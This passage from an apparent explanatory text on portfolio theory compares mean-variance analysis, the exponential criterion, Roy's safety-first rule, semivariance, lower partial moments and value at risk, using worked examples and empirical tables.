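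The first part concerns the shape of indifference curves. In *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk*, Tobin (1958) argued that a risk-averse investor's curves always get steeper as the standard deviation increases, provided that the investor's beliefs belong to a family of distributions with two parameters. In Feldstein's case, an asset with mean M and standard deviation S is worth the sure amount M/√(1 + S²/M²), and the slope of the indifference curve is SM/(M² + 2S²). The curve steepens only until S reaches about 71% of M, then flattens. Tobin's mistake was to write the return as the mean plus the standard deviation times a variable whose distribution never changes. A lognormal distribution has two parameters, but it becomes more skewed as S rises relative to M.

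Feldstein's investor divides money between cash that earns nothing and a risky asset that turns each unit of money into M units on average, with standard deviation S. The investor puts everything into the risky asset, which Tobin called plunging, if M is greater than 1 + S²/M². If the asset's expected return is 5%, that happens for any standard deviation up to 23.5%. Feldstein contrasted this with Tobin's account, in which investors usually hold both cash and bonds.

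Plunging, or putting everything into the risky asset, is weak evidence against the mean-variance rule, because the rule leads to it as well. The mean-variance investor closest to Feldstein's has γ = 1 and plunges if the asset's standard deviation is below 22.4%. The economist Joram Mayshar made a similar objection in 1978, accepting Feldstein's calculation but denying that it had any bearing on the validity of mean-variance analysis. Boyle and Conniffe found that whether an investor plunges depends mainly on relative risk aversion, which is −w·u″(w)/u′(w) for a person with wealth w and utility function u, and always equals 1 for logarithmic utility. Using historical stock returns, they estimated that investors' actual diversification is consistent with a value of about 2.5. At that value, their condition for plunging on Feldstein's asset holds only up to a standard deviation of 14.7%.

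Feldstein's third criticism, about portfolios of several risky assets, is the most serious for Markowitz's purposes. A sum of lognormal returns is not lognormal, so even if the mean and variance fully describe each asset, they do not fully describe a portfolio of two.

### When mean and variance are enough

The mean-variance rule agrees exactly with expected utility under certain restrictions on either the investor's utility function or the distributions the investor can choose from.

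Quadratic utility is the only kind for which expected utility depends on just the mean and variance, whatever the distribution. If u(x) = 2ax − x², expected utility is 2aE − E² − V, where E is the mean and V the variance, because the average of x² is E² + V. *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* derives quadratic utility by starting from an investor who ranks options only by mean and standard deviation. It also assumes that if the investor likes two options equally, they like a random draw between the two equally well, which follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. The investor's indifference curves must then be arcs of circles, as they are under quadratic utility.

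The score E − (γ/2)V does not meet the second assumption. With γ = 0.5, the ticket that pays 1 or 9 scores 1, the same as the sure payment. If a coin toss decides which of the two the investor gets, the chance of receiving 9 is one quarter, the mean is 3, the variance is 12 and the score is 0. The score is therefore not the expected value of any utility function.

Quadratic utility rises until x reaches a and then falls, so beyond this satiation point more money makes the investor worse off. If a is below 6, the investor refuses the ticket that pays 1 or 11, because they find 11 worse than 1. The economist David Baron used the satiation point in 1977 to answer Borch. A quadratic investor who is indifferent between winning 25 and winning 45 has a satiation point of 35, and the contradiction disappears once the investor excludes every option that could pay more than 35. Excluding options by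 their means would not be enough, since Borch's two tickets have means of only 10 and 20.

Tobin had already accepted that a risk-averse investor with quadratic utility must attach no probability to returns above a certain ceiling. The ceiling is the reciprocal of the investor's risk aversion at their present wealth, so an investor whose risk aversion is 4 reaches maximum utility at a return of 25%.

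John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow, who independently developed the standard measure of risk aversion in the 1960s, also noted that quadratic utility makes people more risk-averse as they grow richer. Absolute risk aversion is −u″(x)/u′(x), which for quadratic utility equals 1/(a − x) and so increases with wealth. If a is 100, a person with 20 invests twice as much in a given risky asset as a person with 60. Bernoulli had assumed that aversion to a given risk falls with wealth, and most economists agree with him.

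Tobin's other justification restricts the distribution of returns. The mean and standard deviation determine a normal distribution completely, so anyone who expects normal returns can compare portfolios by those two numbers, whatever their utility function. If the returns of all assets are jointly normal, every portfolio's return is normal too, so Feldstein's third objection does not apply. The ticket problem does not arise either, because a normal distribution that dominates another also has the higher score. If two normal distributions differ in width, the wider one has a greater chance of extreme losses and of extreme gains, so neither dominates. If they are equally wide, the one with the higher mean dominates and has the higher score.

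Gary Chamberlain's 1983 paper on the distributions that imply mean-variance utility extended the result to elliptical distributions, in which combinations of returns with equal probability density form ellipses. These include the normal distribution and some with much fatter tails, but they are always symmetric, and real returns often are not. Pennacchi points out in *Mean-variance analysis* that normal returns are also inconsistent with limited liability. Owners of most assets cannot lose more than they invested, but a normal distribution gives some probability to any loss, however large.

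The value of a company waiting for a court ruling might be normally distributed around one mean if it wins and a lower mean if it loses, and the combination is not normal. Baron and the economist John Chipman argued that investors can ignore random draws between two assets, because a risk-averse person always does better by holding some of each. Their argument covers gambles that investors could create for themselves, but not a lawsuit that has already begun.

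Jack Meyer showed in 1987 that any expected-utility maximiser can rank options by mean and standard deviation alone if their distributions all have the same shape, whatever that shape is. Such options form a location-scale family, in which each option equals a constant plus a multiple of one common random variable. Holdings of cash and a single risky asset always form such a family, because changing the amount in the asset only shifts and stretches the distribution. Meyer's result therefore supports Mayshar's reply to Feldstein.

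The tickets in the table also form a location-scale family, since each pays its mean plus or minus its standard deviation with equal chance. The mean and standard deviation therefore fully describe each ticket, yet the score E − (γ/2)V leads the investor to refuse the best ones. Chipman and Baron warned about this problem. Textbooks often draw any plausible set of upward-curving indifference curves, as if investors could have any of them. Unless the curves come from a utility function that always rises with money, they will usually imply an absurd choice between some pair of options.

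### The exponential criterion

The exponential criterion comes from a utility function that does always rise with money, u(x) = −exp(−γx). The certainty equivalent of an uncertain amount X is

−(1/γ) log E[exp(−γX)],

where E[…] is the average over outcomes. It is also called the entropic or risk-sensitive criterion, and engineers use it under the latter name to control systems over many periods. Raising any outcome lowers exp(−γX) in that case and so raises the certainty equivalent, which makes the criterion monotone.

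For the ticket with γ = 0.5, the average of exp(−0.5) and exp(−5.5) is 0.3053. Its logarithm is −1.186, and multiplying by −2 gives a value of 2.37. An investor using this criterion therefore prefers the ticket to a sure 1 and would give it up only for a sure payment above 2.37.

To see how the criterion relates to variance, write X as its mean E plus a deviation D. The average of exp(−γD) is

1 + (γ²/2)V − (γ³/6)M₃ + (γ⁴/24)M₄ − …,

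where M₃ and M₄ are the averages of D³ and D⁴. There is no term in D itself because the average deviation is zero. Taking the logarithm and dividing by −γ gives the certainty equivalent as

E − (γ/2)V + (γ²/6)M₃ − (γ³/24)(M₄ − 3V²) + ….

The first two terms are the mean-variance score. The third term rewards positive skewness, in which large gains are more common than equally large losses. The fourth penalises fat tails. For a normal distribution every term after the second is zero, so the exponential criterion and the mean-variance score are identical.

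The next table compares the two for the ticket that pays 1 or 11.

| γ | Mean-variance score | Exponential criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.75 | 4.80 |
| 0.2 | 3.50 | 3.83 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 2.69 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 2.37 |
| 1.0 | −6.50 | 1.69 |

At γ = 0.1 the difference is 0.05, and the fourth term accounts for nearly all of it. At γ = 0.5 the expansion is useless, because the variance term is −6.25, the next nonzero terms are +6.51 and −10.85, and later terms keep growing. The criterion itself remains well behaved. For a ticket that pays E plus or minus S with equal chance, its penalty is (1/γ) times the logarithm of the average of exp(γS) and exp(−γS). That average is less than exp(γS), so the penalty is always less than S and the ticket's value never falls below its worst payoff. The variance penalty, (γ/2)S², grows with the square of S and can exceed S.

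A drawback of the exponential criterion is that its absolute risk aversion is γ at every level of wealth. Boyle and Conniffe show that with normal returns the investor puts a fixed amount of money into the risky asset, regardless of wealth. Dulleck and Löffler note that an investor who maximises E − (γ/2)V does the same.

### Levy and Markowitz's test

Actual returns are not normal, and hardly anyone defends quadratic utility. In 1979 Haim Levy and Harry Markowitz asked a more practical question: if an investor knows only the mean and variance of each option, how closely can they estimate its expected utility? They approximated expected utility by

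U(E) + ½U″(E)V,

where U″ is the second derivative of the utility function. This is what remains of a Taylor expansion of utility around the mean when one drops every term after the variance.

They used the annual returns of 149 mutual funds, the annual and monthly returns of 97 shares, and random portfolios of five or six shares. They tried twelve utility functions: the logarithm, five powers of wealth and six exponential functions. For each function they calculated the average utility of every fund, share or portfolio over its past returns, then correlated these averages with the approximations. *Mean-Semivariance Behavior* (Estrada, 2003) reproduces the results, and a selection follows. R is the return as a decimal.

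| Utility function | 149 funds, annual | 97 shares, annual | 97 shares, monthly | Random portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of 1 + R | 0.997 | 0.880 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Square root of 1 + R | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Exponential, γ = 1 | 0.997 | 0.850 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Exponential, γ = 5 | 0.855 | 0.863 | 0.961 | 0.919 |
| Exponential, γ = 10 | 0.449 | 0.659 | 0.899 | 0.768 |

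For funds and moderate risk aversion, the mean and variance are almost all an investor needs. The approximation is less accurate for the annual returns of single shares, which vary more than fund returns or monthly returns, and it breaks down for very cautious investors. But γ = 10 describes extreme caution. An investor with γ = 10 who faced an even chance of gaining or losing 20% of their wealth would pay 13% of it to avoid the risk, compared with about 2% for someone with γ = 1.

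Levy and Markowitz's approximation also penalises variance less than a score with a fixed γ does, because it measures the curvature of utility at each option's own mean. With exponential utility and γ = 0.5, it values the ticket at 3.17, so the investor accepts the ticket. The approximation is still not monotone, since the same investor would refuse a free one-in-a-hundred chance of winning 5.

Estrada repeated the test on monthly returns from 22 developed and 28 emerging stock markets, up to the end of 2000. For logarithmic utility, the correlation was 1.000 in developed markets and 0.996 in emerging ones. With γ = 10, it was 0.907 and 0.731. In the full sample with γ = 10, adding a term for skewness lowered the correlation from 0.759 to 0.577, and also adding one for kurtosis, a measure of fat tails, raised it only to 0.689. This resembles the ticket example at γ = 0.5, where adding terms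 does not bring the expansion closer to the right answer.

A high correlation across a list of funds does not guarantee that the investor picks the best one, and real investors can mix assets in endless proportions. Levy and Markowitz, with Yoram Kroll, therefore extended the question to every portfolio an investor could build from a set of securities, in *Mean‐Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1984). *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* compares the portfolios directly using historical returns, and finds that the mean-variance portfolio was always close to the one that maximised expected logarithmic utility, and in many cases virtually identical.

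According to Aivazian, Callen and Krinsky, in *Mean-Variance Utility Functions and the Demand for Risky Assets*, the 1979 paper brought mean-variance analysis back from the "limbo" in which Borch and other critics had left it. Markowitz continued to defend it on the same grounds. In *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility* (2014), he called it a common mistake to think that the method assumes normal returns or quadratic utility. Either condition is sufficient, but neither is necessary. The method needs a careful choice from the efficient frontier to come close to maximising expected utility for a wide variety of concave utility functions.

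Under this defence, refusing the ticket is still a mistake. Markowitz took expected utility as the standard and mean-variance analysis as a convenient way to approximate it, so an investor who notices that the rule picks a dominated option has every reason to depart from the rule. Others have treated mean-variance preferences as basic. *Mean-Variance Utility* credits the psychologists Pollatsek and Tversky with the first conditions under which a person's choices follow a weighted sum of mean and variance. But axioms that lead to this sum also lead to refusing the ticket, which is a reason to doubt them.

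The most recent defence is Whelan's *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice* (2026), which expands utility to second order around the wealth the investor would have from holding only the risk-free asset. For any smooth concave utility function, the best mixture of risky assets is then exactly Markowitz's, and the utility function affects only how much of it the investor buys. Whelan also added the third-order term and recalculated the portfolio from American returns between July 1926 and February 2026. With two risky assets, shares and long-term government bonds, the proportion of shares in the mixture rose from 40.2% to between 41.0% and 41.6%, depending on risk aversion, and total risky investment rose by between 8% and 14%. With ten industry portfolios, no industry's weight changed by much more than four percentage points.

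This is strong evidence for diversified portfolios and monthly returns. It does not extend to every distribution, because a second-order expansion around a fixed level of wealth is a quadratic utility function with a satiation point. Whelan says the approximation's accuracy depends on the return's higher moments being moderate.

### Skewed returns and options

The higher moments are large for the one-ducat ticket with one chance in a hundred of paying 100. The buyer will probably lose 1 but may gain 99, while a seller with no other tickets to sell will probably gain 1 but may lose 99. Both positions have mean zero and variance 99. With γ = 0.05, both score −2.475, so a mean-variance investor would pay up to 2.475 ducats to avoid either one. Under the exponential criterion with the same γ, the investor would pay up to 0.80 ducats to avoid the buyer's position and 17.12 to avoid the seller's.

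Buying and selling options can produce returns with the same mean and variance but very different risks. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date, and a put option gives the right to sell. The holder can lose only the price of the option. The seller of an option that will probably expire unused usually earns a small fee but occasionally suffers a large loss. A manager whom clients judge only by mean and variance has a reason to sell such options, since the fees raise the average return and the variance does not distinguish the rare large losses from gains.

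The ticket problem also arises for someone who holds a call option. Suppose an investor receives one as a gift, and it has a one in ten chance (p = 0.1) of adding 60 percentage points (G = 0.6) to their portfolio's return, independently of their other holdings. If γ = 4, then (γ/2)(1 − p)G is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.08. Because this is greater than 1, the option lowers the mean-variance score, and under the model the investor should turn down the gift.

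The case for diversification does not depend on measuring risk by variance. Samuelson (1967), dissatisfied with any analysis that used only two moments, stated a theorem that every investor with strictly concave utility should split their money equally among investments with independent and identically distributed returns, however skewed those returns are. Markowitz came to think that semivariance, which averages only the squared shortfalls, was a more plausible measure of risk than variance. Later theorists modified the mean-variance rule to make it monotone.

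## Measures that count only losses

An investor who does not mind unexpected gains can measure risk by bad results alone. A. D. Roy, an economist at Cambridge, proposed such a theory in "Safety First and the Holding of Assets", published in *Econometrica* in July 1952, four months after Markowitz's article. Roy doubted that advice to maximise expected utility would help anyone decide what to buy. Gressis and Remaley (1974) note in *Comment* that both theories explain diversification but have very different objectives, since Markowitz's investor maximises expected utility and Roy's tries to survive. Markowitz later wrote that Roy could claim an equal share in founding portfolio theory.

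### Roy's safety-first rule

Roy's investor names a disaster level d, such as the loss that would bankrupt a firm, and chooses the portfolio with the smallest chance of returning d or less. That chance depends on the whole distribution of returns, but the mean E and the variance V are enough to set an upper limit on it, provided E is above d. In *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) include in the principle a requirement that expected wealth be no lower than the disaster level.

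Let p be the chance of a return of d or less. Every such return is at least E − d below the mean, so its squared deviation is at least (E − d)². These returns therefore add at least p(E − d)² to the variance, and the other returns cannot reduce it, because squares are never negative. Hence p(E − d)² ≤ V, or

p ≤ V/(E − d)².

Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound of σ²/(E − d)² on the probability that the return falls to the disaster level d or below, where E is the mean return, σ is the standard deviation and E is greater than d. Minimising this bound is the same as maximising (E − d)/σ, so Roy's investor wants the mean to be as many standard deviations above the disaster level as possible.

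Suppose an investor in assets A and B regards a loss of 10% as a disaster, so d = −0.10. To put the portfolio's expected return as many standard deviations above d as possible, the investor holds each asset in proportion to its expected return above d, divided by its variance. These values are 0.18/0.01 = 18 for A and 0.22/0.04 = 5.5 for B, so the investor puts 5.5/23.5, or about 23%, into B. The portfolio has an expected return of 8.9% and a standard deviation of 9.0%. Its expected return is 2.11 standard deviations above d, so the chance of disaster is at most 0.22.

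| Disaster level d | Share in B | (E − d)/σ | Chebyshev limit | Chance if returns are normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | 22% | 3.22 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| −10% | 23% | 2.11 | 0.22 | 1.7% |
| 0% | 27% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.9% |
| 4% | 33% | 0.57 | 3.12 | 28.6% |

An investor with a higher disaster level buys more of the riskier asset, because the safer one is too likely to fall below that level. The rule's upper limit on the chance of disaster is very loose, and it is uninformative once it reaches 1. If returns are normally distributed, the chance of disaster depends only on (E − d)/σ, where E is the expected return, d the disaster level and σ the standard deviation, so the rule minimises the exact chance.

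In 1968 Fred Hanssmann proposed probability of survival as an investment criterion, assuming normally distributed returns. *A Comment on “Probability of Survival as an Investment Criterion”* replied that Roy had reached an identical result without assuming any particular distribution. But without normal returns, Roy's rule minimises only an upper limit on the chance of disaster, so the resulting portfolio may not have the lowest chance.

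The limit also reintroduces the penalty on gains. If d is 0, the ticket that pays 1 or a larger prize with equal chance has no chance of disaster, because it always pays at least 1. Yet (E − d)/σ is 2 for a prize of 3, 1.2 for a prize of 11 and 1.1 for a prize of 21, so Roy's rule ranks the smallest prize highest.

In 1966 William Sharpe introduced a ratio to compare the performance of mutual funds. The Sharpe ratio is (E − r)/σ, where r is the risk-free rate. It equals Roy's ratio when the disaster level is r, so it has the same defect as Roy's rule when gains are skewed. With r at 4%, as in the last row of the table, the investor puts a third of the money into B, the mix that every investor holds in Tobin's model with a risk-free asset.

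### Semivariance

Roy's criterion does not measure how bad a disaster is. With d at −10%, a loss of 11% and a loss of 90% count the same. Markowitz discussed semivariance, which does take the size of the shortfall into account, in chapter IX of his 1959 book, also called *Portfolio Selection*. Semivariance is the average squared shortfall below a reference point, with results above that point counted as zero. The reference point may be the mean or a fixed target.

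The buyer and the seller of the one-ducat ticket both face a variance of 99, but their semivariances around the mean differ. The buyer loses 1 with probability 0.99, which gives a semivariance of 0.99, while the seller loses 99 with probability 0.01, which gives a semivariance of 98.01.

Markowitz thought that semivariance tended to produce better portfolios, but he built his theory on variance. *Avoiding the Downside* (Markowitz, Starer and colleagues, 2019) quotes the considerations he weighed in 1959, which included cost, convenience and familiarity. According to *Mean-Semivariance Optimization* (Estrada, 2007), computing the efficient set took two to four times as long for semivariance as for variance. Semivariance also required the entire joint distribution of returns, whereas variance needed only means, variances and covariances. Markowitz expected semivariance to become familiar with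 use. In his Nobel lecture, published as *Foundations of Portfolio Theory* (1991), he said that "semivariance seems more plausible than variance as a measure of risk", because it counts only adverse deviations.

For any symmetric distribution, semivariance around the mean is half the variance, because deviations above and below the mean contribute equally. The two measures then rank portfolios identically, so an investor who expects normal returns gains nothing by using semivariance instead. Markowitz and colleagues suggest the ratio of the variance to twice the semivariance as an indirect measure of skewness. The ratio is above 1 when large gains are more common than equally large losses.

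In the monthly returns that Estrada collected for 1988 to 2000, Argentina had a standard deviation of 17.9% and Brazil 17.8%. The semideviation, which is the square root of the semivariance, was 10.0% for Argentina and 11.9% for Brazil. Argentina was therefore very slightly riskier when measured by variance, but Brazil was clearly riskier when measured by semivariance.

### The reference point

Semivariance does not always solve the ticket problem. The ticket that pays 1 or 11 with equal probability has a mean of 6, and its semivariance around the mean is 0.5 × 5² = 12.5. If the investor scores options by E − (γ/2)S, where S is the semivariance, the ticket scores 6 − 6.25γ and a sure payment of 1 scores 1. The investor therefore refuses the ticket in favor of the sure payment when γ exceeds 0.8, even though the ticket never pays less than 1.

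The threshold was 0.4 with variance and is 0.8 with semivariance only because the semivariance of a symmetric gamble is half its variance. An investor who doubles the semivariance to make the two measures comparable, as Estrada does, refuses the ticket at the same γ as with variance.

The reference point rises with the prize, a problem that a fixed target avoids. In the next table, γ is 1.

| Reference point | Semivariance of the ticket | Semivariance of a sure 1 | Score of the ticket | Score of a sure 1 |
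|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each option's own mean | 12.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Fixed target of 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Fixed target of 6 | 12.5 | 25 | −0.25 | −11.5 |

With a target of 6, the ticket has the same semivariance as it does around its mean. But the sure payment falls short of the target every time, so the investor prefers the ticket. Raising an outcome never increases the shortfall below a fixed target, and it also raises E, so the score with a fixed target is monotone for every γ.

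Semivariance around the mean does help when gains are rare. Suppose an investor has a free chance p of gaining G. The mean is pG, and the semivariance around it is (1 − p)(pG)², so accepting changes the score by

pG × [1 − (γ/2)p(1 − p)G].

The investor refuses the gift when (γ/2)p(1 − p)G exceeds 1. Under variance, the condition was the same but without the factor p. For the gift of a call option with p = 0.1, G = 0.6 and γ = 4, the quantity is 0.108 instead of 1.08, so the investor now keeps the option.

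But a fixed target makes the investor indifferent to risk above it. With a target of 1, the ticket and a sure payment of 6 both score 6. Few cautious people would regard them as equally good. An investor who dislikes risk in that range has to set a higher target.

### Lower partial moments

Roy's chance of disaster and fixed-target semivariance belong to one family of measures, the lower partial moments. The economist Vijay Bawa introduced them to portfolio theory in 1975, and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a model of choice around them in 1977. For a target t and an exponent α, the lower partial moment is the average of (t − x)^α over all outcomes x, where outcomes at or above t contribute zero. When α is 0, each shortfall counts as 1, so the moment is the chance of falling below t. When α is 1, it is the average shortfall, and when α is 2, it is the semivariance.

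Bawa related lower partial moments to stochastic dominance, which compares two options' chances of falling short of each possible target. If one option's average shortfall is no higher than another's at every target, every risk-averse maximiser of expected utility likes the first option at least as much. Comparing options at a single target ranks more pairs, but the ranking depends on the target chosen.

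Fishburn's investor prefers a higher mean and a lower partial moment. He showed that when such an investor also accepts the axioms of expected utility, the utility function has the form

u(x) = x for x at or above t, and u(x) = x − k(t − x)^α for x below t,

where k is a positive constant. Averaging this over the outcomes gives E minus k times the lower partial moment. With α = 2 and k = γ/2, the result is the semivariance score with a fixed target. Fixed-target semivariance is therefore fully consistent with expected utility, unlike E − (γ/2)V.

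The exponent α determines the investor's attitude to risk below the target. Suppose the target is 0 and the investor must choose between a sure loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. Both options have a mean of −50. With α = 2, the partial moment is 2,500 for the sure loss and 5,000 for the gamble, so the investor takes the sure loss. With α = 1, the moments are equal. With α = 0.5, the moment is about 7.1 for the sure loss and 5 for the gamble, so the investor gambles.

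With α = 0, utility drops by k at the target, however small the shortfall. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, took this case from a theorem in Markowitz's 1959 book. An investor who accepts the axioms and ranks options only by expected wealth and probability of ruin must maximise expected wealth minus k times the probability of ruin. Many models of the time instead capped the probability of ruin and maximised expected wealth within that limit. Arzac showed that this approach can select a portfolio that no value of k would justify. In his example, an investor with one unit of wealth is ruined if it falls below 0.5, and can choose among three portfolios of two assets.

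| Share in the first asset | Probability of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 67% | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 1.12 |

An investor with a ruin limit of 0.6 chooses the middle portfolio. An investor who maximises E minus k times the probability of ruin never does, because they would prefer it to the first portfolio only if k were below about 0.40, and to the third only if k were above about 0.79.

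Markowitz had objected to this utility function because it implies that a person already below the survival level would seek risk. Arzac replied that gambling may be reasonable for someone trying to reach subsistence, and cited research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors. He also showed that when returns are normal and expected wealth is above the survival level, the efficient portfolios are the same as under the mean-variance rule.

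Lower partial moments can also tighten Roy's limit, which was the aim of Atwood's *Demonstration of the Use of Lower Partial Moments to Improve Safety‐First Probability Limits* (1985). Only returns below the mean can cause a disaster, so the argument behind Chebyshev's inequality still works if semivariance around the mean replaces V. For symmetric returns this halves the limit, so the portfolio with 23% in B has a chance of disaster of at most 0.11.

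### Why semivariance has no fixed matrix

The covariance matrix, a table of the assets' variances and covariances, can be used to calculate the variance of any portfolio of those assets, because its entries don't depend on the portfolio's shares. Semivariance has no such table, because the years in which a portfolio falls short depend on how much of each asset it holds.

Estrada illustrates this with annual dollar returns on the American S&P 500 and the Japanese Nikkei 225 from 1997 to 2006, with a reference point of 0%. A portfolio with 80% in the S&P lost money in 2000, 2001 and 2002. One with 10% in the S&P also lost money in 1997 and 1998, when the Nikkei fell and the S&P rose strongly. The semicovariances are ten-year averages of the two indexes' squared returns and the products of their returns, with zeros for years when the portfolio made money.

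| | 80% S&P, 20% Nikkei | 10% S&P, 90% Nikkei |
|---|---|---|
| S&P with itself | 0.0082 | 0.0249 |
| Nikkei with itself | 0.0164 | 0.0217 |
| S&P with Nikkei | 0.0102 | 0.0011 |
| Semideviation of the portfolio | 9.6% | 13.4% |

Each column gives the correct figure only for its own portfolio, so an optimiser that changes the shares must also change the matrix.

Estrada proposed an approximation that avoids this. It sets an asset's return to zero in the years when that asset made money, whatever the portfolio did, so the same matrix can be used for all portfolios. For the two portfolios above, the approximate semideviations are 9.7% and 14.0%. He tested it on more than 1,100 portfolios of shares, national markets and broad asset classes, using monthly returns from 1997 to 2006. In each group of about a hundred portfolios, the correlation between the approximate and exact figures was at least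 0.90.

The approximation can only overstate the semideviation, because it leaves out part of the benefit of diversification: gains on one asset that offset losses on another in the same period. For portfolios of two asset classes, it overstated the annual semideviation by an average of 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. For portfolios of the thirty shares in the Dow Jones index, the average estimate was 12.9%, against a true figure of 10.2%. Estrada considers the approximation accurate, particularly for asset classes, but an error of a quarter is large for someone choosing individual shares.

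Estrada complained that semivariance requires obscure numerical algorithms. Markowitz and colleagues answer with an exact method that Markowitz had in 1959, which applies the critical line algorithm to a historical record of returns. One of their examples uses three securities from 1937 to 1954. Without short sales, 1937 counts towards the semivariance of every portfolio because all three securities lost money, and 1938 never counts because all three gained. In 1947 the returns were −7.1%, 16.9% and −9.9%. A portfolio made money that year if it held more than about 37% in the second security and lost money if it held less than about 30%. In between, the result depended on how the rest was divided between the other two.

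For each year in which some portfolios made money and others lost it, such as 1947, a straight line through the set of portfolios separates the two groups. Between these lines, the list of losing years is fixed, and so is the matrix. The algorithm therefore proceeds as it does for variance until the portfolio crosses one of the lines. It then adds that year to the list or removes it, recalculates the matrix and continues. The method needs the past returns for each period, not just their means and covariances.

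### Estrada's tests of mean-semivariance choice

Estrada repeated Levy and Markowitz's test with semivariance in place of variance. He used the same 50 stock markets and twelve utility functions as in his test of variance. He approximated expected utility by U(E) + S × U″(E), where S is the semivariance around the mean. For symmetric returns, the variance V equals 2S, so the formula matches Levy and Markowitz's. The table gives the correlations between this approximation and expected utility.

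| Utility function | Variance, all markets | Semivariance, all markets | Variance, emerging markets | Semivariance, emerging markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of 1 + R | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| Exponential, γ = 1 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.989 |
| Exponential, γ = 3 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.967 | 0.972 |
| Exponential, γ = 5 | 0.951 | 0.977 | 0.928 | 0.968 |
| Exponential, γ = 10 | 0.759 | 0.825 | 0.731 | 0.822 |

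Variance approximates expected utility slightly better for moderate risk aversion, and semivariance does better for cautious investors, especially in emerging markets. This may be because the reward for positive skewness in the expansion of the exponential criterion grows with the square of γ, while replacing V with 2S adds a reward that grows only in proportion to γ. That reward is too large when γ is small. Estrada also tested whether each approximation explained differences in expected utility that the other missed. Both did in almost every case, but with γ = 10 variance added no significant explanatory power to semivariance.

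The averages over all twelve functions were close, at 0.979 for semivariance and 0.973 for variance. The test also compares whole national markets, though an investor can hold a mixture of them.

Estrada's 2007 study compared portfolios chosen using different measures of risk. He used monthly returns from 1988 to 2006 on American shares, shares from other developed countries, emerging-market shares, American bonds and American property. For each measure, he found the portfolio with the highest expected return above the risk-free rate per unit of risk. For semivariance, he used his approximate matrix with a reference point of 0%.

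| | Variance | Semivariance |
|---|---|---|
| American shares | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| Other developed countries | 0% | 0% |
| Emerging markets | 13.2% | 3.0% |
| Bonds | 49.1% | 41.4% |
| Property | 27.2% | 38.5% |
| Expected monthly return | 0.91% | 0.90% |

The semivariance investor moves most of the money out of emerging markets and into property and American shares, with almost no loss of expected return. The semivariance portfolio also has a higher return per unit of its own measure of risk, 0.35 against 0.24. Estrada warns against treating this as better performance, because the semideviation leaves out variation above the target and so is usually smaller than the standard deviation.

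## Measures of the worst outcomes

A bank can absorb many small losses but may not survive one very large loss, so its managers want to know how much it could lose on a bad day. Value at risk (VaR) expresses this as a sum of money. The 95% VaR of a position is the smallest amount that its loss has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. Roy's investor set a disastrous level of loss and minimised the chance of reaching it, whereas a VaR calculation starts with the chance and finds the loss.

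In the early 1990s, managers at J.P. Morgan received a short report each afternoon estimating how much the bank might lose over the next trading day. The bank published its method and data in 1994 as RiskMetrics. The core of the method was Markowitz's formula for the variance of a portfolio, with variances and covariances estimated by giving more weight to recent days. Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.65 then gave the 95% VaR, assuming normally distributed returns.

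Regulators soon adopted the measure. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national regulators agree on common standards, allowed banks to use their own models to calculate the capital they had to hold against trading losses. A bank had to estimate its 99% VaR over ten days and hold at least three times the recent average. At the end of the decade, the paper *Coherent Measures of Risk* described VaR as the principal tool for measuring risk and listed its faults.

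One fault is that VaR depends only on where the worst 5% of cases begin, however large the losses beyond that point. The seller of the one-ducat ticket with one chance in a hundred of paying 100 gains one ducat in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 99 ducats in the other. The seller's 95% VaR is therefore −1, a gain. The buyer can never lose more than one ducat but has a VaR of 1, so by this measure the buyer holds the riskier position. A trader with a limit on VaR therefore has a reason to sell insurance against rare disasters.

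### Two bonds

VaR can also penalise diversification. Suppose an investor lends 100 to each of two companies. Each has a 4% chance of defaulting, which costs the investor the whole 100, and the two defaults are independent. On either loan alone, the chance of a loss is below 5%, so the 95% VaR is 0. On the two together, the chance of at least one default is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, and the chance of two is 0.16%. The chance of losing more than 0 is therefore above 5%, while the chance of losing more than 100 is below it, so the VaR is 100.

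Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss over a stated fraction of the worst cases. For one bond, the worst 5% of cases are the 4% in which the company defaults and another 1% in which nothing happens, so the average loss is (4 × 100 + 1 × 0)/5 = 80. For the two bonds together, the worst 5% are the 0.16% of cases in which both default and 4.84% in which one does. The average loss is (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100)/5 = 103.2, well below the total of 160 for the two bonds measured separately.

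The next table divides the same 200 between the companies in different ways.

| Lent to company 1 | Lent to company 2 | Standard deviation | 95% VaR | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 39.2 | 0 | 160.0 |
| 175 | 25 | 34.6 | 25 | 145.8 |
| 150 | 50 | 31.0 | 50 | 131.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 27.7 | 100 | 103.2 |

The VaR always equals the smaller of the two loans, so an investor who minimises it lends everything to one company. An investor who minimises expected shortfall or variance divides the money equally.

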